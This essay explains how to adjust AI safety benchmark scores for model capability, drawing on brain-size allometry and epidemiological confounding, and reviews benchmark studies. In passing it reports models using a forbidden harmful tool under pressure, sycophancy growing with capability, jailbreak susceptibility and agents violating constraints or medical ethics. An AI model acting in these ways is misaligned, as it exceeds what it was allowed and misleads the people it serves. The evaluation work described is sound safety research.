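# Adjusting AI safety scores for capability: lessons from allometry and epidemiology

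## Residuals, ratios and covariates: the basic tools

Size adjustment is a family of statistical methods for comparing things that differ in size. A horse has a heavier brain than a cat, but it also has a heavier heart, liver and skeleton, so a biologist learns little from brain weight alone except that horses are big. To find out whether the horse's brain is large for its body, the biologist fits a line relating brain mass to body mass across many species, then subtracts the brain mass the line predicts for the horse from the actual value. The difference is called the residual, and the fitted line is the baseline. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, do something similar when they compare the death rates of two towns at equal ages. Researchers now apply the idea to AI because many safety scores rise or fall with a model's general ability, which makes it unclear whether a good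 score reflects work on safety or just a stronger model.

### The power law and its residual

In the 1920s the biologist Julian Huxley studied the claws of fiddler crabs and found that claw size does not grow in simple proportion to body size. Nakagawa, Kar and colleagues (2017), in *Divide and conquer?*, a guide to size adjustment for biologists, write the relation as a power law:

y = a x^b

Here y is the trait, x is body size, and a and b are constants that one estimates from data. The study of such relations is called allometry. The exponent b carries most of the interest. If b is 1, an animal twice as heavy has twice as much of the trait. If b is 0.5, it takes a fourfold increase in size to double the trait. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

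ln y = ln a + b ln x

which is a straight line with slope b and intercept ln a, and ordinary linear regression can fit it. The residual of one animal is its vertical distance from that line:

r = ln y − (ln a + b ln x) = ln(y / expected y)

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original quantities, so this residual measures proportional departure from the expected brain mass. An animal on the line has r = 0. One with twice the expected brain mass has r = 0.69, and one with half has r = −0.69. A mouse and an elephant that both have double the expected brain mass get the same residual, though the excess is under a gram in the mouse and kilograms in the elephant.

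### Why dividing by size does not remove size

A simpler method would be to divide the trait by body size and compare the ratios. Biologists do this a great deal. The trouble shows up as soon as one divides both sides of the power law by x:

y / x = a x^(b−1)

Size cancels out of the right-hand side only if b equals 1. If b is below 1, the ratio falls as bodies get bigger, so small animals have higher ratios only because they are small.

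Brain mass scales with body mass with an exponent well below 1. Steinhausen, Zehl and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Brain-Mass Correlations in Eutherian Mammals*, collected brain and body masses for 115 species of placental mammal and fitted the line brain = 0.0951 × body^0.688, with both masses in grams. In their data the brain makes up about 2% of body mass in humans and 1.9% in house mice, so the two species have nearly the same ratio. But the line predicts a brain of about 0.75 grams (3.7% of body mass) for a 20-gram body and about 205 grams (0.3%) for a 70-kilogram body. The mouse's brain is therefore roughly half the mass expected at its size, and the human's is more than six times the expected mass. The southern flying squirrel has the highest ratio in the sample, at 3.6%, but its brain is only 1.3 times the expected mass.

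The same error turns up within a single species. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*, analysed heart weights from 25,327 healthy laboratory mice. Females of about 16 weeks had hearts averaging 116 milligrams in bodies of 23.7 grams. Females of about 60 weeks had hearts of 140 milligrams in bodies of 37.2 grams. Going by the ratio, the heart seems to dwindle with age, from 4.9 to 3.8 milligrams per gram of body. But the fitted exponent for females is 0.38, and with that exponent a body 1.57 times as heavy should hold a heart about 1.19 times as heavy. The older hearts are 1.20 times as heavy, almost exactly on the line. (The exponent comes from these same mice, so the match is no independent confirmation. It does show how far off the ratio is.)

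A ratio can even reverse a comparison. In one simulation by Oestereicher and colleagues, the trait equals 30 plus 1.5 times size, plus noise, and average size is 35 in one group and 30 in the other. The average trait values are then 82.5 and 75. Dividing by size turns these into about 2.36 and 2.50, so the group with the smaller trait appears to have the larger one, although both groups lie on the same line and do not differ at equal size. In another simulation, the trait is unrelated to size and averages 80 in both groups. Division still produces a difference, about 2.3 against 2.7, only because the groups differ in size. A ratio is safe only when the trait is strictly proportional to size, meaning that the line is straight and passes through zero.

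### The encephalization quotient

The best-known residual in biology is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which is the actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for the body. It is the residual from the log line with the logarithm undone:

EQ = e^r = actual brain mass / expected brain mass

An EQ of 1 means a brain of just the expected size. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, make the link to the regression explicit by writing the expected mass as ten to the power of the fitted log line. Harry Jerison, who devised the quotient, used a fixed baseline for mammals in which the expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 times body mass in grams to the power 2/3. Minervini, Accogli and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*, apply it to several species.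 For a human of 70 kilograms with a brain of 1,350 grams the steps are:

70,000^(2/3) ≈ 1,698

0.12 × 1,698 ≈ 204 grams expected

1,350 / 204 ≈ 6.6

The log residual is ln 6.6, or about 1.89. Steinhausen and colleagues, using their own line, get 6.68 for humans and 0.53 for the house mouse, a twelvefold difference between two species whose ratios are about the same.

An EQ is relative to the animals used for the baseline, as Waugh and Thewissen point out, and biologists still dispute whether the slope for mammals is nearer 2/3 or 3/4. A low residual can also come from a heavy body as easily as from a small brain. Minervini and colleagues found an EQ of 2.42 in day-old piglets and 0.38 in adult pigs. Between those ages the brain grows about fourfold, but the body grows more than a hundredfold. They suspect that breeding and feeding for meat explain part of the low adult value.

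The main reason to adjust for size is that its effect swamps all the others. According to *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019), body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates. Anyone who wants to know whether diet or social life goes with larger brains has to look in the remaining variation, which is less than 10%.

### Comparing at equal values

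Epidemiologists use a similar method for a different problem. They usually want to compare two groups of people who also differ in some other way that affects the outcome. A covariate is a variable held equal when comparing others. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, call this principle a like-with-like comparison, and they open with the example of a study which finds that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. People with more money and schooling tend to own more books and also see a dentist more often, which would explain the finding even if bookshelves have no effect on gums.

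One way to hold social position equal is to stratify, which means splitting the sample into groups with the same social position and comparing people within each group. In an invented example, 80 of 100 well-off people and 20 of 100 poor people own bookshelves. Gum disease affects 10% of the well-off and 40% of the poor, whether or not they own bookshelves. In the pooled sample, 16 of the 100 owners have gum disease, compared with 34 of the 100 non-owners, so bookshelves appear strongly protective. But within each group, owners and non-owners have the same rate of gum disease.

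Stratifying gets awkward when the covariate takes many values, as body mass does, because each stratum then holds very few cases. Regression gets round this by fitting a line. For two groups of animals Nakagawa and colleagues give the model

ln(trait) = b0 + b1 × group + b2 × ln(size) + error

where group is 0 for one set of animals and 1 for the other. The model draws two parallel lines, and b1 is the vertical gap between them, in other words the difference between the groups at equal size. If b1 comes out at 0.1, the second group has about 11% more of the trait at any given size.

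The regression lines may not be parallel, in which case there is no single gap between them to report. Nakagawa and colleagues recommend checking this by adding a term that lets the slopes differ. Another problem arises if every animal in one group is smaller than every animal in the other. A stratified table would show this as empty cells, but the regression still returns a value for b1 by extending each line into a range where it has no data.

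### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether to hold a covariate equal depends on where it sits among causes and effects. Bashir and colleagues define a cause as something that changes an outcome when perturbed. Epidemiologists draw their assumptions about causes as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. Three positions in such a diagram matter here.

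A confounder is a common cause of the two things under study. In the bookshelf example, social position is a confounder because it affects both book ownership and gum disease. Holding it constant removes a misleading association, so one should adjust for it.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. Suppose the researcher now asks how much social position affects gum disease. Knowledge may be a mediator, because people of higher social position know more about looking after their teeth, which keeps their gums healthy. Comparing only people with equal knowledge removes this part of the effect from the result. Epidemiologists call this over-adjustment when the researcher wants the whole effect of social position, but it is the right comparison for finding the effect apart from knowledge.

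With a collider, the arrows point the other way, from two variables into a third. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that selects pupils for academic and sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly correlated among the school's pupils, because a pupil who got in with weak grades is probably very good at sport. Looking only at the school holds the collider, admission, fixed, and this creates the association.

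The arithmetic of adjustment is the same in all three cases, and telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the data. Kalkhoven (2024), in *Athletic Injury Research*, warns that sports scientists who adjust without that knowledge may blame training practices that actually protect athletes.

### From animals to AI models

The AI version replaces animals with models, which are trained systems like those that run chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. Many benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as solve mathematics problems, write working programs, or answer questions in biology or law. Others are meant to measure safety, such as how often a model declines to help with a dangerous request or avoids repeating a popular falsehood.

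A capability index plays the part of body mass. It boils a model's results on many general benchmarks down to one number. A simple way to build one is to express each result as a distance from the average model, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and then take the mean over all the benchmarks. A model at +1 is then, roughly, one standard deviation better than average across the board. The safety score takes the place of brain mass, oriented so that higher is safer. One fits a baseline of safety score on capability index over some reference group of models, and the residual is the adjusted safety score:

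adjusted safety score = actual safety score − score expected at that capability

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline safety score is 40 + 10 × capability index. Model A has an index of 1.5 and a safety score of 58. Its expected score is 55, so its adjusted score is +3. Model B has an index of −0.5 and a safety score of 41. Its expected score is 35, so its adjusted score is +6. Model B is further above the score expected from its capability, but it is still more likely than Model A to help with a dangerous request.

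Even these basic tools do not transfer perfectly to safety scores. Logarithms suit brain mass because it can vary over many orders of magnitude, but a safety score expressed as a percentage must lie between 0 and 100. Its residual is therefore usually given in points, with no direct counterpart to "6.6 times the expected brain". Ratios work less well here than in biology. Biologists can use them only when the relationship is a straight line through a meaningful zero, such as a body mass of zero, which means no body. Zero on a capability index of this kind is just the average model, so dividing a safety score by the index gives a negative number for every model below average and no number at all for the average one.

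### Describing a model and estimating an effect

People might want an adjusted safety score for either of two purposes, and much of the trouble with such scores comes from confusing the two purposes.

One purpose of adjustment is to describe a model relative to its peers. A buyer may want to know which models are unusually safe for their capability, much as a zoologist may want to know which mammals have unusually large brains for their body size. This requires a baseline that fits the reference group well, but no assumptions about causes. Bashir and colleagues make the same distinction between prediction and causation. A smoker's yellow fingertips may predict gum disease without causing it, and capability can likewise predict a safety score whatever the reason for the connection.

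The other purpose is to estimate the effect of something a developer did. Suppose a company adds a new training step and wants to know how much it raised the model's safety score. The company needs to compare the model with the same model trained without the step. An adjusted score of +6 instead compares it with other companies' models of equal capability, which may differ from it in many other ways, so the +6 can't be attributed to the training step alone. Biologists face the same problem with brain size. Humans lie far above the mammalian line, but we can't tell from that why they do. Wartel and colleagues list diet, group living, sexual selection and a long juvenile period among the rival explanations for large primate brains.

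For this second purpose, whether adjusting helps depends on where capability sits in the causal diagram. Suppose companies with large budgets build more capable models and are also the ones that can afford the new training step. If capability itself affects the safety score, comparing models at equal capability removes some of the confounding. But if the step changes a model's capability, and that changes the safety score, capability is a mediator, and the same adjustment removes part of the effect the company set out to measure. Both could easily be true of the same training step.

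## How closely AI safety scores follow capability

Adjusting a safety score for capability is useful only if the two are related. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reported the first broad measurement of this relationship in AI models, correlating dozens of models' scores on many safety benchmarks with their general capability. Some safety scores rose steeply with capability, some fell just as steeply, and others were only weakly related to it. The models are now old, but the method is simple and later work refers back to it.

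### Building the capability index

Ren and colleagues started with 26 chat models, which are models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They collected the models' scores on 12 general benchmarks, covering things like school mathematics, medical exam questions and commonsense reasoning. The scores fill a table called the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. As in the simplest kind of capability index, they standardised each column. But instead of then taking the plain mean along a model's row, they took a weighted sum, where z_ij is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j:

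capability index_i = w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_12 z_i12

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible when the squared weights add up to 1. The resulting weighted sum, called the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance in the table, so one number per model holds most of the information in the original 12.

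Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12 and the variance of the index is about 8.5, which gives the index a standard deviation of about 2.9. Llama-3 70B has an index of 4.58, roughly 1.6 standard deviations above the average model, while the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B has an index of −7.56, about 2.6 standard deviations below average.

The last step is to compare the index with each safety benchmark, after flipping any benchmark on which a high number means danger. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which replaces every score with the model's rank and then correlates the ranks. It is 100% if the more capable of any two models is always the safer one, and −100% if it is always the less safe one. (They write correlations as percentages, so 82% means a correlation of 0.82.) These are some of their results for chat models:

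| Safety benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what everyday morality requires | +82% |
| TruthfulQA | Picking the true answer over a common misconception | +81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Showing little preference for stereotyped sentences | +29% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting attack text found by automated search | −28% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31% |
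| TAP jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that another model wrote and refined | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Getting questions on hazardous biology wrong | −88% |

### Why the signs differ

The questions in ETHICS and TruthfulQA have correct answers, so a model with more knowledge and better reading comprehension will answer more of them correctly. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about things people commonly get wrong.

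WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is an exam too, but with the marking reversed. It tests for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, so a wrong answer counts as safe. A strong model does well on ETHICS and badly on WMDP for much the same reason. (Adjusting the WMDP score for capability would be a strange thing to do, since the knowledge is itself the danger.)

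The sycophancy and jailbreak tests instead measure what a model tends to do. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models, perhaps because they are better at working out what the user wants to hear. The jailbreak correlation was −28%, but with only 26 models its 95% confidence interval is very roughly −60% to +12%, so the true correlation could easily be zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring.

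The warning is a good one, because even a small change in a benchmark can flip the sign of its correlation with capability. BBQ tests for bias with short passages about people from different social groups. In one version, the passage leaves the answer open and the model should say that it can't tell. Scores on this version have a −37% correlation with capability. In the other version, the passage settles the answer, which makes it a reading test, and the correlation is +77%. Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has reported results on the second version as a measure of safety. They also found a similar contrast between two ways of scoring how well a model judges its own uncertainty.

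### What a high correlation implies

Ren and colleagues infer that a benchmark mostly measures capability if its scores correlate highly with capability. They found high correlations for around half of the benchmarks they examined. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

To judge what counts as a high correlation, they use the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, which correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. They treat any correlation below 40% as low.

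The 67.5% standard is too low, though, because it comes from pairs of single benchmarks, whereas each safety benchmark is compared with a less noisy index made from 12. If the index captures 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about the square root of 0.708, or 84%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that, so they still look like capability benchmarks. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, falls well short at 62%, although Ren and colleagues count it among the highly correlated ones.

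Two things can be very highly correlated without being the same. Body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in primate brain size, but weighing a brain isn't just a way of measuring the body. Showing that a safety benchmark measures capability requires evidence about how the benchmark itself works.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models and analysed 48 benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, they predicted which questions each model would answer correctly, giving the model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities should improve the predictions a lot if the benchmarks measure different things. When one benchmark tested ethics and the other tested capability, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.012, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores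 1. The gain was the same for two capability benchmarks, but it was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they refuse harmless ones.

I think this supports the inference better than the original correlations do, at least for ethics benchmarks. But part of the agreement may come from the format of the tests. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared format (such as multiple choice, or free text graded by another model) predicted a high correlation between benchmarks better than a shared topic did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with the free-text refusal benchmarks. All 12 general benchmarks behind the capability index have fixed correct answers, as do ETHICS and TruthfulQA, so a model that is good at this kind of test will do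 well on all of them.

### Newer models also get more safety training

A more basic objection is that developers have worked on safety and capability at the same time, so newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if capability had no effect on safety scores. Release date, or the safety effort that comes with it, would be a confounder, like social position in the bookshelf example. The +82% for ETHICS would then reflect what developers did up to 2024, and we would learn little from it about the benchmark.

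The correlations also depend on how developers train their models. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their most capable models, the −88% correlation for WMDP would weaken and might even become positive, even if the questions stayed the same. The choice of models therefore matters too. Someone who wanted a lower correlation for TruthfulQA could include more small models with heavy safety training.

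The premise about capability is right. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a straight line on release date explains 48% of the variance in the main capability factor, which is a correlation of about 0.69. This allows a rough estimate of how much the objection could explain. If date were the only link between capability and safety, their correlation would be the product of two others:

correlation(capability, safety) = correlation(capability, date) × correlation(date, safety)

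Even if safety followed release date perfectly, the product would be 0.69, below the 0.82 for ETHICS. The calculation uses a figure from a newer set of models, so it is only a rough guide. It also leaves out differences between companies that release models in the same month. A rich company may spend more on both capability and safety, which would confound the relation whatever the date.

A cleaner test uses base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as chat models. Most safety training happens at that later stage, so it can't explain a correlation among base models. Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 of them. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 70%, compared with 81% for chat models, and the correlation for sycophancy hardly changed (−66% against −67%). TruthfulQA scores rose somewhat faster with capability in chat models, so the later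 training may have added something. But the objection that safety training explains the correlation mostly fails for these two benchmarks. The same test is hard to run for jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's refusals, because base models rarely refuse.

Another approach is to split the models by release date. Desai and colleagues divided theirs into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and their findings largely held in both groups. This helps a bit, but each group still covers many months of change in capability and safety training.

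The most direct test comes from medical robotics. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and counted how often each model's response violated medical ethics. Newer models did so less often (a rank correlation of −0.61 with release date), and so did larger ones (−0.36 with size, among the 46 models with openly available weights). In a regression on both size and release date for 45 of the open models, a model one standard deviation larger on a log scale had a violation rate about 10 percentage points lower than one released at the same time, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate 13 points lower than one of the same size.

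Size therefore matters even among models of the same age, contrary to the simplest form of the objection. The effect of date is harder to interpret. It could reflect better safety training, but newer models are also usually more capable than older ones of the same size, so some of the 13 points may be due to capability. The regression can't separate the two because size is its only measure of capability.

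*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers ten leading models in ten languages, gives the objection more support. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where the model had higher accuracy on a general knowledge exam (r = −0.47). The analysis then removes each model's average and each language's average, to test whether a model is safer in the languages it is unusually good at, and the correlation drops to −0.03. Comparing a model with itself holds most of its safety training fixed, so we would expect this drop if the training, rather than the capability, had produced the original correlation. The result is not conclusive, because a model's accuracy may vary so little between languages, once the averages are removed, that noise hides a real effect.

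Newer models are not always safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including Grok (by 23 percentage points) and GPT (by 15).

The objection looks weak for benchmarks that are effectively exams, and much stronger for benchmarks of refusal and other behaviour, where developers can change the score directly through training.

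### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent safety benchmarks often test agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their results vary even more than the earlier ones.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave 12 models tasks that they could complete with either of two tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions clearly forbade the harmful tool, but the safe one always returned an error. Meanwhile, messages from increasingly senior staff pressed the agent to get the job done. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%, though both were strong models at the time. Across all 12, the correlation between Chatbot Arena rating and behaviour was about 0.10. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this refers to safe or harmful behaviour, but at that size it hardly matters.)

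The correlation is low partly because both tools are easy to use and both are supposed to finish the task, so a more capable model has no particular advantage. But with only 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64. This rules out a correlation close to the one for ETHICS but leaves room for a moderate relation in either direction.

By contrast, *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 570 long tasks with simulated tools and found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. When users tried to manipulate the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed safe in 96% of cases and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 3%. Capability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 stayed safe in 31% of these cases and its close successor GPT-5.1 in 82%. Capability helped much less when an innocent user gave vague instructions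 and the agent needed to ask what they meant. Agents stayed safe in 7% of those cases on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 6%.

The relation can also look different within a model family than across all models. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for advice on behalf of people whose options are limited by things like war, statelessness or abusive employers. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales. The "capability" scale measures whether the person could follow the advice, so it is only a loose stand-in for general capability. Another scale measures whether following the advice would be safe.

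Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on "capability" and 0.09 points lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on "capability" and 0.11 points higher on safety. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that gains in capability within these families bring little or no improvement in safety.

Yet across all 15 models, the published scores on the two scales have a rank correlation of about 0.87. Four weak models that score poorly on both scales account for some of this, but the correlation is still about 0.68 without them. The GPT models also fit the within-family pattern less well, since safety rose by 0.49 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly through less physical harm. A baseline fitted to all 15 models would predict a substantial safety gain from Sonnet to Opus, and Opus would then get a poor adjusted score because it did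 not show that gain.

Correlations also vary across other small samples. In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, the correlation between safety and general capability is −0.35 across nine models. Chinese general-purpose models lead on safety, while two American models lead on capability, so the negative correlation may reflect who built the models more than their capability. In *Safety, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which covers eight models operating phones, general capability correlates at 0.91 with one measure but only 0.24 with another, conditional safety. Samples this small can easily mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), one benchmark's correlation with general knowledge fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

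The correlation between capability and safety scores therefore varies in sign and size with the benchmark, the models in the sample and how their developers trained them. The correlation on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the correlation on another, even when both are meant to measure the same kind of safety.

This supports Ren and colleagues' main recommendation that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. They also ask researchers to design benchmarks that don't depend on capability, and developers to claim progress on safety only when it goes beyond what greater capability would have brought. They want researchers to measure the correlations again as training methods change.

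Their advice on research priorities is riskier. They argue that if a safety property rises with capability, it will probably improve in future models by itself, so safety researchers may do better to work on something else. This is reasonable if capability causes the improvement. But if safety training causes it, and developers stop that training because the correlation looks reassuring, the improvement may stop too. Anyone who reports such a correlation should therefore also list the models, their release dates and whatever is known about their safety training.

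## Fitting the baseline: slope, curvature and reference group

An adjusted safety score is only as good as its baseline, because changing the fitted line changes every residual. Biologists have argued for decades about which line to use for brain size, and most of the problems they encountered also arise in some form for AI models.

### Two-thirds or three-quarters

Jerison's EQ formula raises body mass to the power 2/3. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) traces this exponent to a theory that links brain size to the body's surface area, which grows as the 2/3 power of body mass. It traces the main rival exponent, 3/4, to a theory based on the energy cost of brain tissue.

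The difference looks small. To see how much it matters, we can calculate the EQs of five mammals both ways. The two lines below both give an expected brain of 12 grams for a one-kilogram animal, so they differ only in slope:

expected brain = 0.12 × body^(2/3)

expected brain = 0.0675 × body^(3/4)

With round figures for adult animals, the results are:

| Animal | Body | Brain | EQ, exponent 2/3 | EQ, exponent 3/4 |
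|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 kg | 1,350 g | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,800 g | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 3.3 kg | 25 g | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Sperm whale | 37,000 kg | 7,800 g | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| House mouse | 20 g | 0.38 g | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Humans rank first with either exponent, but the elephant and the cat swap places, as do the sperm whale and the mouse. The elephant's brain is 40% larger than expected with one exponent and a third smaller than expected with the other.

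The two lines meet at a body mass of one kilogram and diverge on either side. The steeper line gives an expected brain size (body mass in kilograms)^(1/12) times that of the shallower line, a factor of only 1.1 for the cat but 2.4 for the whale.

The same thing happens with a straight baseline for safety scores. A regression line passes through the average point of the data, so an error in the slope shifts each residual in proportion to the model's distance from average capability. In the earlier invented example, the baseline was 40 + 10 × capability index. Model A, with an index of 1.5, had an adjusted score of +3, and Model B, with an index of −0.5, had +6. If the slope is 8 instead of 10, A gets +6 and B gets +5, so the order reverses. People most want to compare the most capable models, and those models' residuals depend most on the slope.

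The choice of reference group matters just as much. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the human EQ is about seven relative to other mammals but only three relative to other primates. A model's adjusted safety score can likewise look much better relative to all models, including small and old ones, than relative to the leading companies' current models.

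### Two ways to fit a line

Even with the same animals and the same measurements, two fitting methods can give quite different lines. Ordinary least squares, the usual kind of regression, minimises the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Reduced major axis regression takes account of distances in both directions. If x and y rise together with correlation r, the slopes are:

least-squares slope = r × (standard deviation of y / standard deviation of x)

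reduced major axis slope = standard deviation of y / standard deviation of x

The least-squares line is therefore always the flatter of the two, and the gap widens as the correlation weakens.

*Women have Relatively Larger Brains than Men* (Forstmeier, 2011) describes a well-known case in which swapping the axes of a regression reversed the conclusion. The women in one dataset averaged 162.6 cm in height and 1,252 grams in brain mass, and the men averaged 174.8 cm and 1,392 grams. In 1992 Davison Ankney fitted least-squares lines of brain mass on height and concluded that men's brains were about 100 grams heavier at equal height. Dolph Schluter fitted height on brain mass instead and found that women were about 10 cm shorter at equal brain mass, which makes their brains relatively larger.

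The correlation between height and brain mass was only about 0.24 among the women, so the fitting method greatly changed their slope, from 3.1 grams per centimetre with least squares to 12.8 with reduced major axis. Using the steeper lines, Forstmeier estimates that women's brains are about 20 grams heavier than men's at equal height. He warns that this estimate isn't final either, because height is a length while brain mass goes with volume, so the true relation should be curved.

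The right method depends on the purpose, according to *Bivariate line-fitting methods for allometry* (Warton, Wright and colleagues, 2006). It recommends least squares for predicting y from x, and a major axis method when the slope itself is of interest, as in a test of whether the exponent is 2/3. The choice is difficult partly because most of the scatter in such data is real variation, not measurement error. Humans, for example, really do lie off the mammalian line, and more measurement can't determine whether they have large brains for their bodies or small bodies for their brains. Biologists have not settled which method to use. *Ordinary least squares regression is indicated for studies of allometry* (2016) defends least squares even for estimating slopes, while a recent study of damselfly legs, *Expanded tibiae enhance male mating success in the damselfly Platycnemis phyllopoda*, uses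 both methods.

Least squares is the better choice for an adjusted safety score, because the question is one of prediction: what score do we expect from a model of this capability? Its residuals also have zero correlation with capability in the reference group. With a reduced major axis line, the correlation between the residuals and capability is

−√((1 − r) / 2)

Scores on the bias test CrowS-Pairs had a correlation of 0.29 with capability. With that figure, the formula gives a correlation of about −0.60 between capability and the adjusted score, so capable models would get poor adjusted scores just for being capable. A model two standard deviations above average in capability should score about 0.6 standard deviations above average on safety, but the reduced major axis line predicts 2 standard deviations.

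### One curve or thirty lines

So far the baseline has been a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every mammal. In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on more than 1,400 living and extinct species. They found 30 groups that differed in slope, intercept or both. The slope was 0.23 in great apes, 0.51 in the ancestral mammalian group and 1.10 in hominins, the human lineage. They concluded that comparisons of relative brain size are valid only among groups with similar slopes, which would rule out most uses of EQ.

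Venditti and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In their data on 1,504 mammals, the orders with heavier animals tended to have flatter slopes (a correlation of −0.63). This would happen if all mammals lay on a single bending curve, because a line fitted to one order would follow only its own stretch of the curve. They therefore added a squared term:

log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × log(body)²

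If c is negative, the slope falls as bodies get heavier. They compared this curve with separate lines for each order using the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another. They treated any value above 2 as support, and the value in favor of the curve was 156. The curvature did not differ significantly between orders.

The comparison was with one line per order, so it did not directly test the finer groups of Smaers and colleagues. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025), a larger study, came closer. It fitted a curve to 4,679 species, from insects to whales, and then let the curvature vary among 51 smaller groups. Only five groups departed from the common curve, and three of those bent in the same direction but more sharply. One curve now looks better supported than many lines,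 though it does not explain the steep hominin slope.

The curve bends only slightly. Baker and colleagues estimate c at −0.014, so the slope falls by 0.028 with each tenfold increase in body mass, or by about 0.2 over the seven tenfold increases from a one-gram animal to a ten-tonne one.

This is enough to change the verdict on a sperm whale. The straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms and the curve about 7, while the observed brain is about 7.8. The two residuals are:

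straight line: ln(7.8 / 12) = −0.43

curve: ln(7.8 / 7) = +0.11

On the straight line, the whale has 35% less brain than expected for its body. On the curve, it has 11% more.

Where the true relation bends like this one, a straight line runs too high at both ends and too low in the middle. Very large animals then seem to have small brains for their size, a finding that had prompted several biological explanations. The error can also produce false discoveries. If animals with some way of life have low residuals but are also very large, the curve alone could explain the low residuals. Baker and colleagues suspect that some published correlates of relative brain size are artefacts of this kind.

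### Safety scores near 0 and 100

The most capable AI models, like the sperm whale, are at the end of the range with few others nearby. The trend in their safety scores may also bend because a percentage can't go above 100, a limit that doesn't apply to brain mass.

Suppose models with a capability index of 0 score 70% on average, and those with an index of 1 score 88%. A straight line then predicts 106% at an index of 2, so even a perfect model would have a negative residual there. The usual remedy is the logit scale, which replaces a proportion p with the logarithm of its odds:

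logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale 70% becomes 0.85 and 88% becomes 1.99. Another step of the same size gives 3.14, which converts back to 95.8%. A model that scores 97% is 9 points below the straight line but 1.2 points above the logit curve, so switching from the line to the curve changes the sign of its residual, as it did for the whale.

The logit scale also lets us express an adjusted safety score as a ratio, like "6.6 times the expected brain". The model's odds of a safe response are 97 to 3, or about 32, and the expected odds are about 23. Its odds are therefore 1.4 times the odds expected for its capability.

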